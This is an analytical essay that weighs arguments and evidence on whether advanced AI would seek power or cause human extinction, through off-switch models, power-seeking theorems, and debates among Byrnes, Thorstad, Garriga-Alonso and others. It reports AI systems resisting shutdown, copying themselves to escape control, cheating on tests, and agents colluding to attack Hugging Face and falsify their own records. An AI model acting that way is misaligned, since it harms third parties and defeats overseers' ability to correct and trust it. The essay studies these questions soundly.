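An agent that doesn't care about people at all (c = 0) makes the attempt only if q is above 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. At q = 0.5, trying is worth about 0.50 and leaving the switch alone is worth 0.90, so the agent leaves it alone. At q = 0.95, trying is worth 0.94, so the agent makes the attempt.

A machine wouldn't need to hate people to kill them. If it were indifferent to them, it could behave well while it was weak and kill them once it was strong, without any change in how it felt about them. While it was weak, its behaviour would look the same as that of a machine that cared. People who trust AI because it has always behaved well are therefore relying on evidence from machines that would probably lose a fight with humans.

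If the agent is certain to succeed (q = 1), it makes the attempt only if c is below 0.09. An agent that counts the harm to people as even a tenth as important as its goal therefore leaves the switch alone. This supports the doubters, because the agent needs to care only a little about people. At q = 0.95, a c of about 0.04 would be enough to deter it.

People can also reduce the agent's gain of 0.09, which exists because they might interrupt it. If they interrupted good work so rarely that the agent succeeded with probability 0.98 anyway, the gain would be only 0.01, and even slight concern would outweigh it.

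One reason the good news is less certain is that c measures harm relative to the value of the goal. If the goal is worth V points and the agent subtracts a fixed C points for the harm, an agent that is certain to succeed will act whenever 0.09V is greater than C. Fetching one coffee can't be worth much, but if the agent gets a point for every paperclip and could make a trillion of them, a fixed penalty won't stop it.

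Second, c depends on how the agent removes the switch. The agent might lose 0.5 points for killing the people who control the switch, but only 0.01 for secretly copying itself to a computer they don't know about. The same agent would then refuse to kill anyone but would still escape human control.

### What the theorems prove

The switch example uses one assumed goal and made-up numbers. Turner and colleagues asked what holds for most goals, partly because critics such as Pinker, Zador and LeCun had suggested that the whole worry was anthropomorphism. They used a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward in each one. A number γ between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns the highest possible weighted total.

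They define the power of a state s by how well an agent that started there could do, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the total reward an optimal policy would earn from s, and E is the average over reward functions. R(s) is the reward for the starting state, which Turner and colleagues subtract because the agent has no control over it. The factor in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

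In their simplest example, an agent can enter a room on its left, enter a room on its right, or shut down permanently. Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that shuts down gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2. In the right-hand room, it can stay in the better of two states, and the higher of two random numbers averages 2/3, so the room gives it more power than shutdown does. Similarly, if an agent could settle permanently in any of a hundred states and only one was shutdown, random rewards would make shutdown the best choice one time in a hundred.

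Real rewards aren't random, so Turner and colleagues prove a more general result. For any reward function, they consider every way of rearranging its rewards among the states. In certain environments, each arrangement that favours shutdown has a partner, with some rewards swapped, that favours staying on. Arrangements that favour shutdown therefore never outnumber those that favour staying on, and they are a minority when there are enough other states to settle in. "Most reward functions" means a majority of these arrangements. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most ways of assigning rewards make it best not to let the ghosts kill you straight away, even though few of them resemble the game's real score.

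This result isn't true by definition. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an environment in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. Yet the move to the lower-power state is optimal twice as often, because seeking more power would be a detour.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they assume a lot. Their agent is perfectly optimal and can observe the whole state of a finite world, and hardly any real system comes close. They give every arrangement of rewards the same weight, although developers try to choose good ones. Their result is about avoiding shutdown and keeping options open. It remains a conjecture that powerful agents would go on to take resources from everyone else, and they say they don't yet formally understand when seeking power leads to disempowering others.

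*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes two later theorems that relax some of these assumptions. In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers that need not be optimal, as long as someone could direct them toward many different goals. In 2023, Krakovna and Kramar argued that an agent that learns its goal in training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation, if that goal could be any that fits its training. *The Veto Variable* concludes that researchers have proved or measured power-seeking in the settings where they can currently do so. That may describe the models fairly, but no company chooses its system's goals by shuffling rewards.

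### From useful to catastrophic

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the most detailed criticism of these arguments. The philosopher David Thorstad says they blur three claims:

1. Power would help agents with many different goals.
2. Many intelligent agents would pursue power.
3. They would pursue it so far that humanity permanently lost control of its future.

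The case for catastrophe depends on the third claim, but its defenders mostly argue for the first. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. In terms of the switch example, his q is 1, and his c is high enough to stop him.

Thorstad then challenges the theorem's reliance on counting states. Suppose developers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states where the agent does things like counting sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, most reward functions favour going there. Either this easily solves the problem, or a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat them as one. Thorstad finds the second option more plausible, but in that case the number of states is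 a poor guide to what an agent will do. The objection is good because the theorem's result shouldn't depend on how finely someone divides up the same activity.

His other main objection is that the rearranged rewards have little to do with any real agent. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one. If we add blackmail and murder to the things he could do to her, most arrangements of his values favour a crime, yet he is no more dangerous than before. Neither his values, which came from his upbringing, nor a machine's goals, which come from training, are random.

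These objections work well against treating the theorem as a forecast, but they leave open what training does produce. Thorstad's decency came from a human brain and childhood, and Byrnes would say that it depended on Approval Reward, which a machine may not have. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* adds that punishing such behaviour could backfire. Power often helps a system get results that its trainers reward, so if they punish power-seeking only when they notice it, the system may learn to seek power discreetly.

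Thorstad thinks LLMs are less likely to go wrong in this way than the simple systems in most examples. One such system learned to collect keys when its trainers wanted it to open chests. He also tested a scenario of Russell's, in which a machine told to cure cancer quickly gives everyone tumours so that it can run more trials. He asked the chatbot GPT-4o whether it would consider doing this if it were a superintelligence with that task, and it said it would not, giving sensible moral reasons. This is evidence against the idea of a literal-minded machine that can't tell what people mean. Like the models' answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas, it is much weaker evidence about motivation.

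Tarsney tries to defend what he thinks is true in the original idea without relying on rewards. He models an agent's future as a tree of choices and chance events that ends in various outcomes, and gives the agent random preferences among those outcomes. He concludes that power helps with most goals, but that we often can't tell which of two options offers more power unless we know what the agent wants. For example, someone who knows only that a student is ambitious can't predict whether she will choose law or medicine, since each career makes some things possible and others harder.

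The prediction improves when an agent has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. If one option gives it control over almost everything, we can predict its choice without knowing exactly what it wants. This matches the switch example, in which an indifferent agent acts only when it is very likely to win. Experiments on weak systems therefore can't settle the matter for either side. Tarsney doesn't claim to vindicate the whole argument for catastrophe, and he thinks it is unclear whether power-seeking tendencies will be hard to remove reliably.

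### Machines that don't maximise

Tarsney's agents always choose whatever gives them the highest expected value, but real systems may not maximise anything. An LLM may pursue a task for an hour and drop it when a user changes the subject. Some researchers reply that failing to maximise consistently exposes an agent to guaranteed losses, so training would gradually remove such behaviour, but Tarsney is sceptical of this.

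A simpler reply is that an agent doesn't have to maximise anything to remove an off switch. It only has to compare two plans and choose the one more likely to work. Companies want agents that do this, because an agent that gives up at the first obstacle isn't very useful. But the less consistently a system pursues a goal, the harder it is to predict what it will do from the fact that power would help it. An inconsistent system would also find it harder to carry out a long plan against people trying to stop it.

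The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects to the idea that a machine's goals must be open-ended. In *Why HAL 9000 Was Afraid to Die and Real AIs Aren’t*, published by Human Progress, he points out that no chess program resists being switched off just before checkmate, because its goal covers only that game. He thinks developers should give every AI goals that apply only while it is running and always give way to new instructions. They could also cut an AI's reward to zero if it resists shutdown. He compares AI development to the domestication of animals, since people keep the systems that are friendly and obedient. He says it would be reckless to make AIs compete for survival on purpose. Without such deliberate competition, he thinks rogue AI would most likely arise by accident, if systems escaped and copied themselves in the wild, where natural selection would favour the ones that were hardest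 to switch off.

Limited goals would help a good deal. A robot that has delivered its coffee has no further reason to stay on, and one with an hour to work can't spend ten years gathering power. But limiting the goal only partly limits what the agent may do to reach it. In an exchange with readers that Human Progress published, Boudry gave the example of a killer drone instructed to find its target and blow itself up, and asked where its instinct for self-preservation was. A reader answered that it would preserve itself until it reached the target. Boudry replied that the drone would only be carrying out a strategy and wouldn't mind if someone cancelled the mission. He is right if its designers made it accept cancellation. But even though the mission ends in the drone's own destruction, the mission alone would still give it a reason to dodge anyone who tried to shoot it down.

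The chess program is also a convenient example because it has no information about switches or the people who use them. Boudry's claim that today's LLMs are completely indifferent to shutdown is too strong, since some have interfered with it in experiments, though he regards this as role-play. Another reader objected that a system may not learn the goals its developers specified, so it might not learn a rule against resisting shutdown.

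Boudry conceded in the exchange that an AI could do terrible harm without any humanlike motive, but he argued that taking over the world against human opposition would require long-term planning and stable goals, and that these won't appear automatically as machines get smarter. That may well be true, though developers have commercial reasons to add at least the long-term planning on purpose, because a system that can run a project for months can replace more human work than one that only answers questions.

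### Whether people would be worth keeping

Even a selfish machine might prefer trade to conflict. War uses up resources and its outcome is uncertain, while people could offer the machine labour, electricity and knowledge. Thorstad reports a related argument by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow that disempowering humans could reduce a machine's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

In the switch example, suppose that 0.10 of the agent's 0.99 chance of success depends on people's willing help, which it would lose if it turned on them. Its chance without that help is 0.89, so it does better to leave the switch alone, even if it is certain to win and doesn't care about anyone. As in the repeated Trust game, this reason to cooperate lasts only as long as the agent needs people.

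Economists would add that trade can benefit both sides even when one is better at everything. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because her time is worth more in the operating theatre. But a superintelligence, unlike the surgeon, might be able to build another secretary who works for almost nothing, and take the first one's house to use the land for something more profitable. It would then gain from trading with people only if their work was worth more to it than the land, energy and materials that keep them alive. Similarly, people kept millions of horses while their labour was worth more than their upkeep, and stopped needing most of them once engines could do the work more cheaply.

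## What the behaviour of existing AI systems shows

People who doubt that advanced AI would kill everyone can point to the AI systems already in use. LLM chatbots usually answer politely, try to help and accept correction. LLMs learned from human writing, so they may have picked up some human decency. If that decency lasts as they become more capable, they probably would not cause human extinction.

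Some people who worry about extinction have noticed the same thing. The interviewer in *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* approached Byrnes after trying the latest version of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and finding it surprisingly capable and still friendly. The interviewer wanted to work out how much less to worry about the future as a result.

### The case for optimism

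AI safety researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2025) argues in *Alignment will happen by default* that the good behaviour of AI models will probably continue. The usual account of the danger predicts that if developers keep rewarding a system for an imperfect measure of what they want, it will gradually acquire goals they don't share. Developers have applied more and more reinforcement learning (RL), yet he finds that models have only become better at doing what their developers intend. He compares them to the world's smartest 12-year-old, nice and somewhat naive.

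Much of Garriga-Alonso's evidence concerns dishonesty. In an experiment by the safety organisation Apollo, an LLM played a trading agent called Alpha. A colleague told Alpha that news of a merger was coming and warned that using the tip would be insider trading. After another colleague said the whole firm was counting on it, Alpha bought 2,000 shares. Garriga-Alonso thinks Alpha inferred, as a junior employee might, that its bosses wanted the illegal trade but didn't want to ask for it. The rate of such behaviour fell almost to zero when Apollo's instructions strongly discouraged it and rose almost to 100% when they strongly encouraged it. He also cites Cundy and Gleave, who cut a model's rate of lying from 25% to 5% by training it against a lie detector that reads its internal activity.

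Optimists also have an older answer to MIRI's comparison of AI developers to natural selection, which left people with a taste for junk food. They argue that natural selection could not penalise a love of ice cream because ice cream did not exist when human tastes evolved, whereas developers can penalise bad behaviour as soon as they see it, in a machine trained on a great deal of writing about what people value. This is a good answer for situations that come up in training, but a weaker one for situations a machine will meet only once it is powerful, which will be as new to it as ice cream was to humans.

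Garriga-Alonso considers the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to take over. *An Explication of Alignment Optimism* basically trusts current models, but admits this is mostly because they couldn't seize power if they tried. Similarly, the agent in the off-switch example had no concern for people but left the switch alone while it was likely to lose.

He replies that models write out their reasoning before they act, that they are too weak to hide a plot there unless someone trains them to, and that nobody has ever seen one scheming to take over the world. He sees no reason why they would suddenly start. This is the optimists' best argument, because it doesn't rely only on how weak models behave. But it holds only if the written reasoning is a fair record of what drives a model, and if people can still read that reasoning when models are much stronger.

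His description of models as honest didn't match several readers' experience. One said that models lied to him every day, and shared a conversation in which ChatGPT apparently couldn't read a scanned document but supplied quotations from it anyway. Another replied that a model guessing at a document's contents will naturally guess something suitable, so this needn't be called a lie. We can't tell from the transcript which reader is right, because lying and honest guessing could have produced the same text.

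Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, on programming tasks that were impossible to do properly. The testers asked it to tell them if a task was unreasonable, but it still cheated 35% of the time. Clear instructions almost eliminated the insider trading, but they didn't stop this cheating, so misunderstanding what people want can't be the only reason models misbehave. Cheating on a programming test is still very different from hurting someone.

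Garriga-Alonso later added a note calling his remarks on insider trading naive, "perhaps like the rest of the post".

### Two ways to do something impressive

Byrnes has a different reason for not being reassured by polite chatbots. His *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) is a dialogue with an imaginary optimist about artificial superintelligence (ASI). The optimist says ruthlessness is a very strange and specific thing to expect of a machine. Byrnes agrees, since almost nothing in the world is ruthless, but he adds that a thing like a clod of earth, which isn't ruthless, can't do anything impressive either.

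A machine that chose its actions at random would have almost no chance of running an innovative company for years or inventing a new field of science. If a machine could do these things, something must explain how it finds the right actions. Byrnes thinks only two explanations work in practice.

Byrnes thinks LLMs get nearly all their abilities from imitative learning, or copying what people do. The people they imitate are mostly not ruthless, so the LLMs aren't either.

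The other is consequentialist planning, a search for whatever will bring about a result. The search itself doesn't exclude cruel or dishonest methods. In *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI* (July 2026; "AGI" stands for artificial general intelligence), Byrnes describes a graduate student who used simulated evolution to produce a program that played five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an infinite board. The program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and it won by default. The student hadn't designed it to crash other programs. Byrnes says that anyone who worked with such systems before LLMs became dominant will have similar stories.

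He thinks this kind of search would also distort well-meant goals. If a machine's goal is for people to be happy, forcibly drugging them may be the surest way to achieve it. A penalty for lying would in effect punish only the lies that are caught.

Byrnes then argues that superintelligence needs planning, because it would have to go far beyond what humans already know how to do. If LLMs remain imitators, they will never reach superintelligence, and some other kind of AI eventually will. LLMs could reach it only if somebody turned them into planners. He thinks a new kind of AI is the more likely route, but in both cases he expects the AI to be ruthless unless researchers make a breakthrough first.

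One reader asked how anyone knows that these are the only two possibilities. Another replied that they are the only two methods people have got to work in decades of trying. That is a fair reason to take the list seriously, but it doesn't show that the list is complete. A third commenter pointed out that people also learn by noticing things that surprise them. This doesn't look much like imitating anyone or pursuing a goal.

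The argument also makes Byrnes's position hard to test. He admits that today's LLMs provide no evidence either way about the systems he fears, which will frustrate a doubter who wants something concrete. But if he is right about the two methods, the doubter has the same problem, because years of good behaviour from systems that imitate would be little evidence of how systems that plan would behave.

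### Whether a machine could copy human restraint

The best objection to this argument came from a commenter, Victor Levoso, who pointed out that people are planners too. The people who invented writing and steam engines did so by working towards results, and most of them didn't murder anyone. A machine that learned to plan by imitating people might also learn their restraint. Levoso thinks developers would probably make ruthless planners by accident, but he felt that Byrnes hadn't answered the cleverer optimists.

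Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which millions of LLMs are sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans have been in a similar position since 30,000 BC, and they developed science and industry without outside instruction. Byrnes asked whether the LLMs would have done anything comparable.

Byrnes thinks they couldn't, at least in their present form. In his example, Joe spends a month learning category theory, a branch of mathematics. An LLM can imitate Joe as he is before the month or after it. But Byrnes says it can't imitate the way Joe changes in between, or at least not well enough to do the same with a subject nobody has invented yet.

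To make progress in the box, the machines would have to keep retraining themselves on their own new ideas, with some way to choose which ones to keep. Their errors would build up if they kept whatever seemed right, and if they kept whatever worked, "what works" would become their objective. Byrnes expects that objective to shape more and more of the system over the centuries, while the influence of the original human text fades.

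As a made-up example, if each century in the box added as much training material as the machines started with, human writing would shrink to half of the total after one century and an eleventh after ten. But a small share could still have a large influence. Most adults learned their basic manners from a small part of everything they have been told, and they judge much of what they hear later by the values they already have.

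Another commenter replied that developers could keep training a machine's character while it learned, and that the machine could check new ideas against the values it already had. The commenter thought this would more likely than not produce nice AIs, but was more nervous about superintelligence. Byrnes asked where the data for this retraining would come from. In his experience, people who work on LLMs assume that someone will solve the problem of open-ended learning and don't think hard about how. He suspects that any solution that works will make the AI ruthless.

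Byrnes makes a good case that human writing alone won't keep a self-teaching machine decent forever. His case that the machine must then become ruthless is weaker, and his own view of the human brain provides the main counterexample. He thinks the brain chooses actions entirely by reinforcement learning and planning, yet most people care about one another. He attributes this to drives such as Approval Reward, which nobody yet knows how to build into a machine. Planning and kindness can therefore go together, and the disagreement is about whether developers will learn how to combine them in time.

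His July essay is a little more hopeful than his February one, whose main argument ends with everyone dying. In July he called reinforcement learning and planning a "terrifying" way to build powerful AI but not a "guaranteed-fatal" one, and he said a solution probably exists. The change is mostly in emphasis, since in February he already expected disaster only if no such solution arrived.

### How much RL it takes

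Companies now use a great deal of reinforcement learning (RL) on their LLMs, so Byrnes's distinction is only useful if he can say how far today's models are still imitators. He tried to do this in *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, also from July 2026. He estimated that RL uses perhaps 20% of the computing power in training, though it could be over half, but argued that it accounts for a far smaller share of what the models can do.

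One way to compare the two is to ask how much each stage of training improves a model's chance of completing a task. The improvement, measured in bits, is

bits = log₂(probability after training / probability before training)

Byrnes illustrates this with made-up numbers. A model that outputs random text has one chance in 10^100 of completing a task. If imitative learning raises this to 0.1%, it contributes about 322 bits. If RL then raises it from 0.1% to 90%, it contributes about 10 bits. Some studies have found that models without RL can usually solve the same problems as models with it if they get enough attempts, but Byrnes warns that those studies are out of date and didn't use the best models.

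He also points out that people can still mostly read the reasoning LLMs write down. RL generally rewards only the final answer, so it doesn't train models to keep their reasoning in plain language. If RL had completely remade these models, he would expect their reasoning to be closer to gibberish.

Counting bits can mislead because some matter much more than others. A commenter noted that a model learns an enormous number of facts from human text, such as what a particular bakery is known for, and that hardly any of them affect whether it is dangerous. Its goals might take very little information to specify, and that information could come from RL. Byrnes called this a very reasonable view.

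In the same discussion, he gave an example of how much a small change can do. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, and a model has a 10% chance of getting each one right. It will succeed about once in 10^20 attempts, or practically never. If RL raises the chance to 95% per step, the model will succeed about 36% of the time, without having learned any new kind of step. The same would be true of a long plan to cheat. A model could have every skill the plan required and seem harmless for years because it always lost track of what it was doing, until further training made it more persistent.

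Byrnes concludes that LLMs get some niceness from imitation and that RL gradually dilutes it, though he doesn't know how fast. He is worried because a comparatively small amount of RL has already caused obvious problems and companies plan to use more. If companies keep increasing RL and their models become steadily less inclined to cheat, doubters will have evidence against his account. That evidence wouldn't be conclusive, because he accepts that developers can reduce the damage in other ways.

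Byrnes, one of the more pessimistic researchers, doesn't expect LLMs themselves to cause human extinction. He was confident that future LLMs couldn't wipe out humanity and then build an advanced civilisation of their own. He also leaned towards thinking they couldn't wipe out humanity at all, though less confidently. He therefore largely agrees with the doubters about LLMs, which are the only kind of AI most of them have used.

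### Different training, different faults

In *Four LLM loss functions → four flavors of LLM misalignment* (August 2026), Byrnes sorted the bad behaviour of LLMs by the kind of training he thinks produced it. He said he was relying on other people's reports and wasn't a heavy user of LLMs himself.

| What the training rewards | Typical fault, according to Byrnes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting human text | Any human vice | Microsoft's Bing chatbot of 2023, known as Sydney |
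| Approval from human raters | Flattery | OpenAI's GPT-4o |
| Passing an automatic check | Doing anything that gets a pass | The attack on Hugging Face |
| Approval from another LLM | Tricks that fool the judge | Models that make failed work look successful |

The chatbot Sydney is a problem for anyone who finds it comforting that LLMs learn from people. It acted proud, jealous and spiteful, and tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife. Byrnes says it had no reinforcement learning, so it presumably learned this behaviour from human writing.

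In a well-known experiment on what is called emergent misalignment, researchers gave an LLM further training on examples of insecure code, and it began to show a range of human vices that had nothing to do with programming. Anthropic later studied models that learn to cheat during training, and found that they pick up less other bad behaviour if the developers tell them that the cheating is allowed. Garriga-Alonso takes this to mean that a model that cheats usually comes to see itself as bad, and that the permission prevents this.

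If he is right, an LLM's character is something like a role it has learned from people, and a fairly small amount of training can switch it to a worse one. Doubters can take some comfort from this, because a good role may spread in the same way. But human writing contains plenty of good and bad roles, and doesn't by itself determine which one a model will play.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious case so far began in July 2026, when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can break into software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but within days about 700 of them were jointly attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

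Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, tried to find out why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Ryan Greenblatt works for the safety group Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents’ actions and written reasoning.

To pass, an agent had to exploit a particular weakness in a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. Some of the tasks had been made impossible by mistake. Agents stuck on these tasks started looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents eventually used the resulting message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

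The agents took less than four hours to develop a cheat that worked for every task, according to Greenblatt's summary. But they believed that the automatic scorer would also read the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended weakness, so they set out to deceive it. Some tried to replace the programs they were supposed to attack, and others tried to alter their own records. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort, and Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

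As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up the check that worried the agents, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

This is strong evidence that a machine does not need a special motive, such as hatred or a desire for power for its own sake, to do serious harm. The agents were trying to pass a test, Hugging Face seemed to have something useful, and they went after it even though they recognised that this was outside their assignment. They also worked hard to avoid getting caught, which fits Byrnes's remark about penalties for lying.

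The case is just as much a problem for the idea that capable machines are cooperative by default, because the agents cooperated with each other in ways that did not benefit the people at OpenAI and Hugging Face. They shared discoveries, divided up the work and followed one another's instructions. Some ran experiments that risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. One reacted to the message board with "OH MY GOD!" and expressed delight at finding other agents. Much of this looks like teamwork learned from people, so reinforcement learning may not fully explain it.

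At least one AI agent behaved as people who doubt the danger would hope. A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* pointed out an agent that worked out what the others were doing, called it malicious and refused to take part. The reader wanted the agent honoured by name.

There are good reasons not to treat the attack as typical. OpenAI had asked these agents to break into software, so their hacking is much less alarming than if an assistant had done the same while booking someone's holiday. Many of them had an impossible task. One of the models was an internal one that OpenAI describes as highly persistent. Only a small minority of the agents found the message board, although most of those active on it at the attack's height joined in.

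The investigation had limits too. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though the investigators say that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the report. They had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for their experiments.

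These findings give mixed support to Garriga-Alonso's argument about written reasoning. The agents discussed their cheating openly, which let the investigators see what they were trying to do, and the report shows no sign of a plan to kill anyone or take over the world. But the agents also researched how to falsify the records that people would use to check on them. About 7% of the records the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it on a small scale. If AI systems get better at falsification, people may not be able to rely on such records for much longer.

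A doubter might answer that the agents' goal was as limited as a chess program's. The machine that Yudkowsky and Soares describe does differ in this way, because it has goals it can pursue indefinitely. The attack shows how little an agent may care about what its methods do to others, but we can't infer from it whether companies will build machines with such open-ended goals.

Doubters may also expect OpenAI and its competitors to learn from the attack and fix the problem. Byrnes thinks this confuses two solutions. The first, which he calls control, is to block each trick a ruthless program finds. Programmers have always been able to do this, because the program can't do much in the meantime and the programmers get the last move, but he thinks it will fail against a machine that can plan around them. The second is to give the machine good intentions. That would be a lasting solution, but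 researchers have had ruthless programs to study for decades and still don't know how to do it.

That may be too gloomy about LLMs, which have at least some good intentions to build on, or behave as if they do. But the fixes have to come before AI systems can do something irreversible. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which gives her personal view, Cotra called the attack a major warning shot and said it "might be the last one we get".

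## Who has to prove what

If Cotra is right that the attack on Hugging Face could be the last warning, people who wait for proof may wait too long. Doubters can reasonably reply that a claim isn't true just because it would be terrible if it were. Each side tends to think the other has the burden of proof, partly because people use that phrase to mean three different things.

Suppose a woman finds a strange mushroom on a walk and wants to fry it, and her friend says it will kill her. He has made a claim, so by the ordinary rule of debate he owes her a reason. She can add that few kinds of mushroom are deadly, so his claim has a low prior, meaning it was improbable before either looked closely at the mushroom. She still shouldn't eat it until someone identifies it, because she stands to gain a snack and could lose her life. This rule for deciding whether to act holds even if her friend can't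 give a reason and the mushroom is probably harmless.

People can agree about one of these and disagree about another. Reason's reviewer, who asked for extraordinary evidence, was mainly talking about the prior. Yudkowsky and Soares were talking about action when they compared AI with bridges, so both points could be right.

### The word "default"

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, an imaginary optimist objects that Byrnes can't call an unprecedented belief the "default" and leave everyone else to disprove it. Byrnes answers "OK" and, when pressed, gives his positive argument, which starts from how a machine could find actions that achieve anything impressive. He doesn't dispute that he owed an argument, though he never says so outright.

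By "default", Byrnes means what will happen unless researchers invent new techniques. That is a forecast, and calling it a default doesn't make it more probable. The same is true of the doubters' expectation that a capable machine will be cooperative by default. Someone who says only that she isn't convinced has made no forecast, but if she says that superintelligence will be safe, she has made one about a machine nobody has built, and she needs to give a reason too. Byrnes and his optimist can follow the same rule of debate and still disagree strongly, because they start from very different priors.

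### How far evidence should move someone

The effect of a prior is easiest to see with odds. A probability of 10% is the same as odds of 1 to 9. When new evidence arrives,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the evidence if the claim is true ÷ its probability if the claim is false)

Suppose two people read about an experiment whose result is ten times as likely if the extinction claim is true as if it is false. One started at odds of 1 to 9,999, or one chance in ten thousand, and moves to 10 to 9,999, or about 0.1%. The other started at 1 to 9, or one chance in ten, and moves to 10 to 9, or about 53%. They agree about the strength of the evidence and neither has made a mistake, but the first still thinks the claim is almost certainly false, while the second now thinks it is more likely true than false.

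Four pieces of evidence that strong would bring her to about 50%, so she can still be persuaded. They would have to be independent, however, and ten essays that repeat one argument are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. People also disagree about how strong the evidence is. Byrnes says that the good behaviour of today's LLMs is no evidence either way about the systems he fears, which in effect sets the ratio at 1 and leaves everyone's odds unchanged. An optimist would say that such behaviour is much more likely in a world where advanced AI turns out well.

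### Where a low prior comes from

Many people start with a low estimate of the risk because they have heard predictions of doom before. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023), Michael Nielsen recalls growing up in the 1980s with fears of nuclear war, overpopulation, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer. In his twenties, he noticed that many of the direst predictions hadn't come true. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol to protect the ozone layer, while urbanisation, birth control and better food production mostly defused the "population bomb". He came to think that pessimists often mistake "I don't know of a solution" for "there is no solution".

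The record of failed doomsday predictions is a good reason to be wary of the next one, but a weaker reason than it looks. Some of the predictions failed because people acted on the warnings, as they did with the ozone layer. And no one would survive to confirm a correct prediction of human extinction, so any that people can look back on will have failed, however great the danger was.

Sceptics have made bad predictions too. Nielsen's *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024) gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, a senior American commander in the Second World War. Leahy said that the atomic bomb would never go off, and that he spoke "as an expert in explosives". He was an expert, and he had taught physics and chemistry. But nothing he knew about ordinary explosives suggested that two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city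 when brought together.

Much therefore depends on what a person compares superintelligence with. If she thinks of cars, pesticides and airliners, she will remember that people usually learned to manage new technology, though often after too much harm. If she thinks of the arrival of a cleverer species, she will remember that humans wiped out large mammals on most continents. There has never been an agent more capable than people, so such an agent has no track record, safe or dangerous.

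In 2016 the economist Bryan Caplan answered a list of four claims by Yudkowsky. He agreed that AIs aren't "automatically nice" and that a machine could kill people without hating them. But he called "not automatically nice" a "flimsy reason to worry", because no creature, group or species is automatically nice, including humanity. He said Yudkowsky needed a stronger premise, that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being *dangerously* un-nice. He found that plausible only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he thought such AIs would be no scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

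Caplan is right about the logic, since the lack of a guarantee against the bad outcome doesn't show how likely it is. But a reader pointed out that he had also accepted instrumental convergence. If that is true, someone could build a dangerous machine by accident.

Caplan's lack of worry therefore depends mostly on rejecting the claim that AI might become far more capable than people very quickly. He said he would be grateful to have self-driving cars within ten years. Driverless taxis were carrying passengers in several American cities before the ten years were up, so he was a little too cautious, but a decade of steady progress isn't the sudden leap he was denying.

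Nielsen suspects that training explains some of this disagreement. He thinks economists have a weaker sense than physicists and chemists of how much may remain undiscovered in the physical world, just as physicists often have poor intuitions about scarcity. If so, a prior based on years of expertise in one field can still be a poor guide outside it.

### Eight weeks of argument

People with different priors should come closer to agreeing as they share evidence. In the spring of 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether they do. In its forecasting tournament the year before, AI experts had been far more worried about AI than "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of predicting events. This time, the institute asked people who disagreed to work together to find out why, in what is called an adversarial collaboration.

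*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) describes how eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing with eleven experts concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested the concerned experts. The main question was the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

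| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, before the project | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, after it | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI better than people at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Extinction or another severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
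| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |

The groups' estimates hardly changed, and some of the change had nothing to do with the discussion. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Raising a sceptic's estimate from 0.12% to 20% would take evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if the catastrophe is coming than if it isn't.

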